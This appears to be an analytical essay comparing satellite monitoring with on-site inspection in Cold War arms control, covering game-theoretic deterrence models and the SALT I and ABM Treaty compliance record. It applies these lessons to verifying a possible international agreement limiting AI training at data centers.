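# Satellite Monitoring versus On-Site Inspection: Compliance Records and What They Imply for AI Agreements

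## Satellites, inspectors and how compliance is judged

Arms control agreements are promises between states about the weapons they will build, test or deploy. Since the late 1950s, agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have usually included ways for each side to check on the other. Each side typically watched from outside the other's borders with satellites, radars and listening stations, and under some agreements it also sent inspectors. A few agreements included no checks.

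A treaty limiting the training of the most powerful AI systems could use satellites to find and watch data centers, the large buildings full of specialized chips where companies do this training. To estimate how well states would comply, a forecaster would start with the record of similar past treaties, called a reference class. Choosing that class is difficult because treaties that states monitored only from a distance fall between two clearer groups, those with inspections and those with no checks at all. If the remotely monitored treaties have a record like that of inspected ones, satellites might be able to do much of the monitoring in an AI agreement. If their record is closer to that of unchecked treaties, an AI agreement without inspectors deserves about as much trust as an unverified promise.

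### National technical means

National technical means of verification (NTM) is the diplomatic term for systems that a state runs itself to monitor another state from outside its territory. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, lists photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, and points out that governments would operate all of these for intelligence anyway. On-site inspection happens inside the territory, usually through a visit by a foreign or international team, though Woolf also includes manned posts outside a facility and sensors placed nearby. Cooperative measures are steps a state takes to make itself easier to monitor, such as handing over data on its forces or parking missiles in the open for satellites to photograph.

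The phrase came from a dispute over nuclear tests. In an official history, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) wrote that the United States could not tell a significant number of underground explosions from earthquakes by their seismic signals, so it wanted a limited number of inspections each year. The Soviet Union answered that "national means of detection" were enough. At the Geneva talks of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), the American delegate complained that the Soviet approach relied on such means alone. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession; the Americans and British asked for seven. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow negotiations, and the Western envoys said they would accept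 a ban without inspection in three environments. The treaty of August 1963 therefore covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but left underground tests, which were hard to identify from afar, legal.

In *The Faces of Verification*, the RAND Corporation analyst Perry (1977) traces the phrase "national technical means". According to Perry, "existing means of detection" entered the test-ban talks in 1961, and the Soviet side introduced the word "technical". Perry places the full phrase in the 1963 treaty, which looks like a mistake. The physicist Allan Krass dates its first use in a treaty to 1972, in the chapter *Technology and politics* of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

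Most of what happened in between was due to satellites. The United States had photographed the Soviet Union from orbit since August 1960, and in 1963 Moscow quietly stopped objecting. By 1968 American analysts trusted the pictures enough to state flatly that no new complexes for intercontinental missiles had appeared in the past year, according to Dwayne Day's *Arms control and satellites* (The Space Review, 2022). Perry describes how American policy followed. In October 1967 a Pentagon official, Paul Warnke, suggested publicly that the United States could rely on its "own unilateral capability". From July 1968 Washington was privately ready to do without close inspection, and in 1970, when the Soviets refused to discuss inspection any further, it stopped asking. Some people at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, were uneasy about this. Day quotes an officer there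 who wanted a colleague to "temper the optimism" of the negotiating team.

### Article XII and Article V

On May 26, 1972, the two governments signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted missile defenses, and the SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement impose the same three duties, in text that is identical except for the name of the document.

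Each party must use its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law." The negotiators never specified what that prohibited. The only clarification Perry reports is an informal Soviet statement that flights by the U-2, an American spy plane, counted as espionage.

Each party must also not interfere with the other's NTM, provided those means operate lawfully in the sense just given. The proviso matters because, as Krass notes, Moscow never accepted American listening stations in third countries as legitimate, so in the Soviet view nothing protected them from jamming.

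Finally, the parties may not use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by NTM, though they need not change current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A state that had always assembled its missiles under a roof could continue to do so. Perry records a feeling among Americans, within a few years, that the Soviets were taking unfair advantage of this clause, and Woolf observes that the agreements did not specify which activities counted as impeding verification.

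They also did not define NTM. According to Krass, the Americans feared that an incomplete list would strip protection from anything left off it, while the Soviets reportedly did not want to legitimize the stations in third countries. The vagueness left room for new technology but made later disputes likely. It also meant that the United States relied on photographic satellites to check a treaty for six years before a president, Jimmy Carter, admitted in 1978 that they were photographing the Soviet Union. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle arguments about compliance, and there the two sides could raise ambiguous situations in private and volunteer information.

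### A spectrum of access

Later agreements let the watching side come closer. In order of physical access, the arrangements run as follows.

| Arrangement | What the watching state gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed verification | Only what its intelligence services find anyway | Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads (2002) |
| NTM alone | Remote monitoring, with rules against interference and deliberate concealment | ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) |
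| NTM with cooperative measures | Exchanged data, and weapons with visible differences that satellites can pick out | SALT II (signed 1979) |
| Routine inspection of declared sites | Visits to listed places, to check the data | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) |
| Permanent monitoring at factory gates | A standing presence outside a plant that could make banned items | INF Treaty; START (1991) |
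| Challenge inspection of undeclared sites | A visit on demand to a place under suspicion | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |

Real treaties combine several of these. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, had gate monitoring, routine visits, inspections of "suspect sites" and elaborate cooperative measures. *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification* (Glaser, 2020) reproduces a clause requiring a party, on request, to open the roofs of its shelters for mobile missile launchers and leave the launchers beside them or halfway out, so that satellites could count them. Challenge inspections were proposed before any treaty used them. In July 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sketched a complete test ban in which a suspicious state could demand a visit and withdraw from the treaty if the other side refused. An accused state could also invite inspectors in to clear its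 name.

The table ranks agreements by how much access to territory they allow, which is what "intrusive" usually means in this field. In the introduction to SIPRI's *Verification*, Krass imagines a homeowner whose neighbors photograph the property from the air, tap the telephone, read the mail and question departing guests. By the usual convention none of this is intrusive, because nobody has entered the property. A less intrusive method can therefore reveal more, and a state may well learn more from a good satellite than from a restricted visit. Inspection rights on paper can also mean very little. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allows inspection of any facility on the continent, but it permits only peaceful installations there. Woolf notes that a visit would therefore reveal nothing about military forces unless somebody had already broken the treaty. A forecaster who sorted agreements by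 whether the word "inspection" appears in them would still put the Antarctic Treaty in the same category as START.

Woolf writes that the United States and Russia collect most of their compliance information through NTM even under treaties with inspections, which confirm that information and fill in the rest. The useful comparison is therefore between NTM alone and NTM with inspections. Inspections and NTM are also less independent than the table suggests. When American officials debated a test ban in 1965, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a few inspections a year would hardly help, because secret tests would remain "undetected and unknown" and nobody would have grounds to ask for a visit. That objection is weaker for routine visits to declared sites, but it is strong for hidden sites, because somebody has to suspect a place before anybody can inspect it. It would apply to a hidden data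 center as much as to a hidden test.

The groups are also hard to treat as reference classes because states did not assign verification at random. Perry observes that governments leave verification out when they trust each other, or when violations would be obvious or unimportant. The Moscow Treaty fits this pattern. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told the Senate in 2002 that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that merely wrote down reductions both had already announced. A good record for unverified agreements may therefore reflect how little the parties wanted to cheat.

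Treaties verified by NTM alone have a different bias, because they favor limits that satellites can see. A secret American paper, declassified by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 2025, warned that negotiators are tempted to choose constraints they can verify over ones that matter more for stability. For example, counting missile-defense complexes is easier than policing improvements to air defenses. Treaties with inspections came late in the Cold War. Intrusive measures first appeared in a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe, and the INF Treaty was the first to apply an extensive set of them on American and Soviet soil. Relations between Washington and Moscow were soon better than at any time in the Cold War, so this improvement may deserve some of the credit that inspectors get.

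### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party complies. Enforcement is what the other parties do in response. People often conflate the three, and a treaty can fail at any of them.

The middle step, deciding whether the evidence amounts to a violation, is essentially political, according to Woolf. Krass gives the example of a rule in SALT II that forbade raising a missile's throw-weight, the payload it can carry, by more than 5 percent. Monitoring might establish a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence, and somebody would then have to decide whether to call it a violation. At the enforcement step, a government can say nothing in order to protect its sources, ask for an explanation, accuse the other side publicly, build up its own forces or leave the treaty. Many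 American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought that Washington would catch Soviet cheating and then do nothing, in which case sharper satellite cameras would not have helped.

American governments have never demanded certainty from verification. In the 1970s the standard was "adequate" verification, which Woolf defines as high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It believed that the Soviets broke rules even where they gained no military advantage, and that tolerating this was politically harmful, so it asked for "effective" verification, which would catch lesser violations too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* took "effective" to mean emphasizing on-site inspection. In practice the new standard was close to the old one. When the arms negotiator Paul Nitze defended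 the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he claimed high but imperfect confidence that the Soviets could not keep a militarily meaningful force hidden. "Effective" remains the official term, and Gleason (2024) stresses that it has never meant foolproof.

### What a compliance record contains

The same history would get different grades under the two standards, so it helps to break a compliance record into parts. The most visible part is the charge, a party's formal or public allegation that another has broken the agreement. Charges are easy to count but hard to interpret. In a 1975 hearing, a senator suggested that changes to Soviet missiles were a clear violation. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, replied that they violated "our interpretation of our unilateral statement", and was not sure that this bound the Soviets to anything. Confirmed violations are a much narrower category,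 covering only breaches that the violator has admitted or that rest on evidence nobody seriously disputes any more.

Neither count includes breaches that nobody found, so a poorly monitored treaty can look well kept. Inspectors who enter buildings and check serial numbers, meanwhile, will find small discrepancies that no satellite would see. Raw totals of violations could therefore easily make compliance with inspected treaties look worse than it was.

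Judging compliance also requires deciding whether a violation is militarily significant, meaning large enough to change the balance that the agreement protects. Experts can disagree about this even when they have the same facts. In 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected any undetected underground tests to be small and unlikely to affect the strategic balance, while the Joint Chiefs thought that secret testing could shift it in the Soviet Union's favor.

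Detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by another party. Perry thought this lag mattered more than whether the violation was discovered at all. New weapons are slow and extremely expensive to develop, and a state caught only after partly deploying one may gain about as much as a state that is never caught.

Krass explains that no monitoring system can eliminate false alarms, or suspicions that turn out to be wrong. A less sensitive system raises fewer of them but misses more real violations. In 1965 American officials estimated that a seismic network could identify all but about nine events a year above magnitude 4.5. Other intelligence might explain many of those nine, but any that remained could have been earthquakes or forbidden tests.

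The last item is whether the violator corrected the violation. Remote monitoring has a particular disadvantage here, because a government that wants a violation to stop must usually reveal that it knows about it, and perhaps how it found out. To get around this problem, the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed in May 1969 a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system used only to check treaties. The US government could cite this system in public when a secret satellite had made the discovery. The Nixon administration rejected the idea.

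## What theory predicts about detection, deterrence and secrecy

Monitoring can prevent violations as well as reveal them, because a government may decide not to cheat if it expects its rival to find out. Since the early 1960s, when the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies, game theorists have tried to work out how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating.

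### When cheating pays

Suppose that complying with an agreement is worth 0 to a state. If the state cheats and nobody notices in time, it gains G. If the other side catches it, it loses L, perhaps because the agreement collapses and an arms race follows. With a detection probability of p, cheating has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when

p < G / (G + L).

If G is 2 and L is 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. A monitoring system that caught only one violation in four would therefore deter a calculating government, although a government that cheated anyway would probably get away with it. Avenhaus derives this condition for arms control treaties in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), along with a similar one for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers have no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine,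 so a high fine can make up for infrequent checks.

A larger gain from cheating raises the detection rate needed to deter it. If L stays at 8 and G grows to 32, monitoring has to catch four violations in five. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the example of a state that is good at nuclear technology. A few extra warheads change little if its limit is a hundred but a great deal if its limit is zero, so a complete ban needs closer monitoring.

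A state that broke an AI agreement might gain a decisive lead over every rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of an AI agreement by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. Good verification helps on this measure too, because it makes a large lead harder to build and so reduces G. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) adds that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

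The loss, L, depends on whether the other side responds. With G at 2, cutting L from 8 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. An old American worry is that Washington would catch cheating and do nothing, which would lower L. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, still argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process.

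Estimating p, the probability of detection, is also harder than it looks, because a violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, the detection probability of a whole system is therefore roughly that of its weakest part. If satellites would reveal 95 percent of new weapons factories but only 5 percent of secret production in old ones, the system's p is about 0.05.

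Detection also has to come early enough for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of advanced AI, one of them six months behind the other. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2, and a country that gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. The gain from cheating undetected (G) is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so monitoring only needs a 32 percent chance of exposing it within those 12 months. But computing power keeps growing during the pause. By month 24, a secret program could catch up in under six months, and monitoring would have to be about twice as intensive. If the two countries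 start level and any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring is enough.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. Even if they were right, a breakout attempted under the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which would worry anyone who thinks a single breakout could be catastrophic. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone.

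All of this assumes that cheating is tempting. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes that assumption for a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is restrained, and would race only out of fear. G would then be negative, and monitoring could be quite imperfect because it would only have to reassure the two sides. Gan assumes the opposite, that each country would most like to advance alone. The disagreement is about what winning alone would be worth, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values in the model.

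### What an alarm means

In the threshold model, monitoring either catches a violation or misses it, but Krass writes in the SIPRI study that a satellite photograph or a seismic trace is at best useful for identifying suspicious activity.

In this invented example, a state could have broken an agreement in each of 1,000 periods and did so in 100 of them. Satellites raise an alarm in 80 percent of the periods with a violation and in 10 percent of those without one. Inspectors follow up every alarm, confirming 95 percent of the true ones and wrongly upholding 10 percent of the false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the following results.

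| Outcome | Periods with a violation | Periods without one | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites raise no alarm | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Satellites raise an alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Inspectors uphold the alarm | 76 | 9 | 89% |
| Inspectors dismiss the alarm | 4 | 81 | 5% |

The absence of an alarm alone cuts the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. After an alarm, the chance is slightly below half, because compliance is so much more common than cheating that false alarms outnumber true ones. Inspectors' visits then separate the 170 alarms into 85 that are probably real and 85 that almost certainly are not.

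In this example, the inspectors find no additional violations because they never visit the 20 cases that the satellites missed. They also wrongly clear 4 of the violations that the satellites caught, so the share detected falls from 80 to 76 percent. But they cut the false alarms from 90 to 9. That matters for deterrence because few governments would abandon a treaty over a 47 percent chance that the other side had cheated. If a government will act only when it is at least 80 percent sure, adding inspectors to satellites raises the effective chance of detection from zero to 76 percent.

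False alarms also make compliance less attractive. If a false accusation happens with probability α and lowers a compliant state's payoff by F, the threshold in Avenhaus's model becomes (G + αF)/(G + L). With G and L unchanged, F = 4 and α = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.24.

Avenhaus also found that if false alarms harm the inspecting side too, it would rather not check a state that it expects to comply. But once it stops checking, the state can gain by cheating. In the model, the inspecting side can solve this by publicly committing to check at a known false-alarm rate. A treaty that makes inspections routine arguably does something similar.

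The example's results depend on how often the state is assumed to cheat. If it cheats in only 1 percent of periods, the chance of a violation is 7.5 percent after a satellite alarm and still only 43 percent after inspectors uphold the alarm. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the satellites'. But a plant that looks suspicious from orbit for innocent reasons may well look suspicious from the inside too, and a guilty state may have time to clean up before inspectors arrive. Woolf warns that additional data can complicate the analysis if they are unreliable or conflict with existing data.

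### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, if monitoring has no side effects, some imperfect level of access will always support a deal, however tempting cheating may be. They attribute the rarity of arms control to monitoring's side effects. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and the other may respond with war or an arms race of its own. Giving the second state more access raises the chance that it notices any arming, but also improves its prospects in a conflict. Access must therefore be high enough to deter cheating, but low enough that the monitoring state does better by keeping the deal than by exploiting what it has learned. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. If satellites and spies already provide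 enough information, the two sides can sign a closed deal, with no access. Otherwise they need an open deal, with a level of access that meets both conditions.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what other secrets are nearby. Under a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons, inspectors would visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Under a ban on turning that material into bombs, they could have to search many military bases for small-scale work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the CIA observed that freer inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. Daley expects the same tension in monitoring AI.

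The INF Treaty negotiations fit the theory well. The missiles were on mobile launchers and could escape satellites, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." The Soviets refused, expecting espionage. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could do in the United States under the same rule. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have opened even Kellogg's cereal plant to inspection. The CIA advocated dropping on-site inspection altogether.

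One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. This was enough to tell the missiles apart without exposing the rest of the SS-25. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the agreed size.

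At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Akhromeev, objected to inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganized state of the Soviet divisions. The civilian leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as part of a Soviet reassessment that found inspections militarily safe, but it is about as plausible that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted agreements and stopped deferring to his generals.

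The 2002 Moscow Treaty is hard to reconcile with the theory. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on a single day, December 31, 2012. Woolf explains that they never agreed on which warheads counted, so neither could check the other's figure. According to the theory, states sign a closed deal only when their own intelligence is good enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman could reply that even very poor monitoring was sufficient because nobody was tempted to cheat. But in their model a state with no wish to arm needs no treaty, and they set that case aside as uninteresting, although governments evidently do sign treaties in that case.

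That reply does not apply to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union violated on an enormous scale. The treaty's later history fits the theory better. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefense program.

Other writers think that politics matters more than secrets. Krass argued in the SIPRI study that the technical ability to verify agreements far exceeded the political will to make them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of verification matter. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opposition results mostly from the trade-off. If inspections exposed no secrets, each government could accept as many inspections as the other side's hawks demanded.

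This is a good answer to hawks who doubt that anyone would detect cheating, but not to those who think their own government would ignore it no matter how closely it monitored the other side. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role in her work. According to the New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

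### Limits that suit the satellites

The threshold model shows how badly the compliance record could mislead if negotiators favor limits that satellites can monitor. Suppose negotiators are considering ten limits, and a party gains by cheating on any of them if the probability of detection is below 0.2. Satellites would catch violations of six of the limits with a probability of 0.9, and violations of the other four with a probability of 0.05. Negotiators who have only satellites will agree to the six and drop the four. The parties then comply with all six, and a historian later finds that satellite monitoring has a perfect record. That record is accurate for the six limits, but it gives no reason to expect compliance with the other four, where the model predicts cheating every time.

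States sorted limits this way before satellites existed. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could easily count them. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscription let armies expand quickly. Inspectors might have helped, but Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. The slow pace of battleship construction would also have given rivals years to respond to a secret ship, which kept G low as well as p high.

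SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could reliably observe only the launchers. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with a 1964 proposal to freeze missiles and bombers, which failed when both sides balked at inspections. They attribute the difference to the arrival of spy satellites. That explanation is too simple, because the satellites were already in orbit by 1964, although they later improved. Coe and Vaynman also concede in a footnote that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse.

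Negotiators also cared about more than visibility. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the ABM Treaty to show that the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once, including stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. The selection effect is therefore probably weaker in practice than in the example with ten limits, where detectability is the only factor.

It still matters for AI, because the things an agreement might limit differ greatly in how visible they are. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the overlap between civilian and military technology affects arms control. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones, and limits on such technology require better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. An agreement that capped the number of very large data centers would resemble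 the six visible limits. An agreement that restricted what the chips inside them compute would be much closer to the other four, so the good record of satellite-monitored treaties would be poor evidence that states would comply with it.

Selection distorts the record of inspected treaties in the other direction. If Coe and Vaynman are right that states accept inspectors only when satellites and spies are not enough, inspected treaties tend to cover weapons that are easier to hide. A somewhat worse record for inspected treaties would therefore not show that inspection works less well than satellites.

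## How SALT I and the ABM Treaty fared under satellite monitoring

The SALT I Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty are the best-documented agreements that states monitored only from a distance. Between 1973 and 1979, the United States raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with them, and the Soviet Union raised six about American compliance. The State Department published an account of all fourteen in July 1979, when the Carter administration was seeking Senate approval of SALT II.

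### Launchers and large radars

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. The United States counted 1,618 such Soviet launchers at the time, including those under construction. The Soviet Union could also have up to 62 modern missile submarines with up to 950 launch tubes, but it had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube beyond 740.

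The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile-defense sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each country had to place new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outward. The treaty also banned mobile defenses and any attempt to turn air-defense weapons into defenses against long-range missiles.

The satellites of the time were suited to monitoring silos, submarines and large radars. They dropped their film to Earth in capsules, about one a week during a mission, so they could easily miss something that moved or changed quickly. A silo or a missile-defense radar took many months or years to build and then stayed in place. Mobile defenses were harder to rule out. Dwayne Day writes in The Space Review that the NRO's worst-case plan called for six flights a year of its HEXAGON satellite instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million,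 to search Soviet built-up areas for them.

Warheads were even harder to monitor. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim them at separate targets. These missiles release several objects in space, but so did American spy satellites, which returned their film in two capsules, or four for HEXAGON. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reviewed everything an observer could measure, including the time and place of release and each object's weight, drag and propulsion, and found nothing that would reliably distinguish a warhead test from a film return. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads, though this was partly because the Americans wanted MIRVs themselves.

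### How a question reached Geneva

American questions about Soviet compliance began with the intelligence agencies, which compared what they had collected with the text of the agreements. A January 1976 Pentagon paper described the next steps. The White House aide James Connor (1976) forwarded it in *SALT Compliance* with President Gerald Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics." If analysts suspected a problem, a working group from the main departments and the CIA decided whether it raised a question of compliance. Serious or disputed cases went to a panel of senior officials. Only the president could decide to raise the matter with Moscow, through diplomats or in the Standing Consultative Commission.

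The Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year. The two commissioners normally told each other in advance what they would bring up. One side described the activity that worried it and asked for an explanation, and the other answered then or at the next session. The side that had asked then watched for any change in the activity before deciding whether to close the question, keep it open or leave it to the negotiators of the next treaty. A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to make sure it did not reveal how the United States got its information.

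Nobody in the Commission could rule that a party had broken an agreement. Krass stresses in the SIPRI study that the Commission's members assumed the agreements should survive and treated apparent violations as problems to solve. They also worked in secret. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, defended the secrecy in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a closed hearing that the committee later published. In Graybeal's experience, privacy allowed the two sides to clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. The Pentagon conceded that official silence may also have encouraged rumors and false allegations.

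The Commission did not take up compliance until a special session that the United States requested in January 1975, more than two and a half years after the signing.

### What Washington asked

In early 1973 the Soviet Union began digging new silos in its missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they violated Article I of the Interim Agreement, which banned new launchers. President Richard Nixon raised the issue with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June, and the Soviets replied that the silos were command posts for launching missiles from other silos. Some people in Washington had guessed this, but nobody could confirm it.

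More of the silos appeared through 1974, and new intelligence supported the Soviet explanation. The Americans still worried that the Soviets might convert the silos later, and estimated that there could eventually be about 150. According to the State Department's account, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing, Washington closed the question in early 1977, satisfied that the silos were command posts. The false alarm took more than three years to clear up. American intelligence had noticed the construction within months but needed much longer to establish its purpose. A visit would probably have shown what the silos contained much sooner, though not what the Soviets might do with them later.

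The dispute over the SS-19 missile was about what counted as a "heavy" ICBM. Article II of the Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on a definition. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would consider any ICBM heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest light one then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume than the older SS-11.

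The Soviets had stayed within a separate 15 percent limit on enlarging silos, and American officials found no violation. But the Pentagon paper in Connor's file called the deployment a possible circumvention that showed "utter disregard" for the American statement. It warned that on the Soviet interpretation, a missile slightly smaller than the largest Soviet type would still count as light. The Soviets had exploited an ambiguity, which better satellites would not have prevented. SALT II later defined the boundary between light and heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight.

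The question that came closest to a real breach of the ABM Treaty concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defense system. Article VI forbade testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. In 1973 American listening systems picked up a signal like the SA-5 radar's during Soviet missile tests. Analysts linked the signal to missiles re-entering the atmosphere in April 1974, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking the missiles. The United States raised the matter in the Commission that February and detected no such tracking after that month.

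The Soviets explained that they had used the radar only as a measuring instrument. The treaty did not restrict that use, and the Americans had said in 1972 that they would not object to it. The Pentagon was skeptical because the Soviets had other radars that could have taken the measurements without raising suspicion. It called the case the "one debatable exception" to a record without clear violations. The State Department pointed out that turning the SA-5 into a missile defense would have required many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system, which never happened. The purpose of the tests remains uncertain. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of testing in an ABM mode.

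The Soviet Union broke the rules for dismantling old launchers. Procedures that the Commission worked out in 1974 required each old ICBM launcher to be dismantled within four months of the day its replacement submarine left for sea trials. They also required that restoring an old launcher take at least as long as building a new one. The Americans designed the procedures to be strict, since only the Soviets had launchers to dismantle at the time.

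By early 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers, but they were late with 41. The United States had decided to complain, but the Soviets admitted the delay first. They promised to finish by June 1 and to send no more replacement submarines to sea until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* gives reason to doubt that they finished on time. By early October 1976 the Soviets should have completely dismantled 67 launchers, but the agency could confirm only 39. Another 20 were essentially finished, with some equipment still at the sites. Since 39 is fewer than the 51 due months earlier, the Soviets seem to have met the June deadline only if "essentially finished" launchers counted.

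The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, called the Soviet assurance in June a lie and charged that Moscow had exceeded the limit of 740 submarine launchers since August 1975. The CIA's Raymond McCrory answered at the Senate hearing that passing 740 was legal as long as replacement was under way, and that the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers by then. He knew of no evidence that they ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. McCrory also described an American miscount. Analysts had expected the Soviets to report being 6 launchers over the threshold, but the Soviets reported 23, and the analysts then established that this figure was right. They had been unsure whether one more submarine had started its sea trials. The satellites did not always give an exact count at a given date, even for objects as large as submarines.

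A similar but smaller problem arose with launchers at a missile-defense test range. The Soviets reported dismantling the excess launchers according to the agreed procedures, but American intelligence found that they had not fully followed those procedures for several of them. These launchers were out of service and had no strategic value. Washington complained mainly so that future reports would be accurate.

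Concealment was harder to judge, because the agreements prohibited it only if it was deliberate and impeded verification. Soviet efforts to hide weapons programs increased substantially in 1974. The Americans raised activity at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at a missile-defense range and covers on sections of submarine hulls. None of this had yet prevented them from verifying either agreement. The Soviets denied that concealment was expanding and pointed out that American shipyards covered submarines too. By April 1975 some of the practices had stopped, and the Americans dropped the matter. In 1977 they objected to a large net over a test silo. The Soviets said the rule did not apply there, but removed the net.

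In October 1975 a new missile-defense radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where Soviet test missiles landed. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars at existing test ranges, but the Americans had left Kamchatka off the list of ranges they presented in 1972. The Soviets had neither accepted nor corrected that list. Washington raised the issue on December 8, and the Soviets answered on December 19. An older missile-defense radar had been there in 1972, so Kamchatka could reasonably count as a test range. The two sides agreed that it did, and that the Soviet Union had only one other.

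Some suspicions never reached the Commission. That same autumn, an American early-warning satellite detected bright flashes in several parts of the Soviet Union. The flashes raised fears that the Soviets were using lasers to blind American satellites, which would have violated both agreements. Analysts concluded that the source was burning natural gas from broken pipelines.

### What Moscow asked

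The most serious Soviet complaint was about shelters over American Minuteman missile silos. The United States had used small shelters since 1962 to protect construction work from the weather. In 1973, while strengthening the silos, it switched to much larger ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were up at any time, each for up to four weeks. The Soviets regarded them as deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters were only for bad weather.

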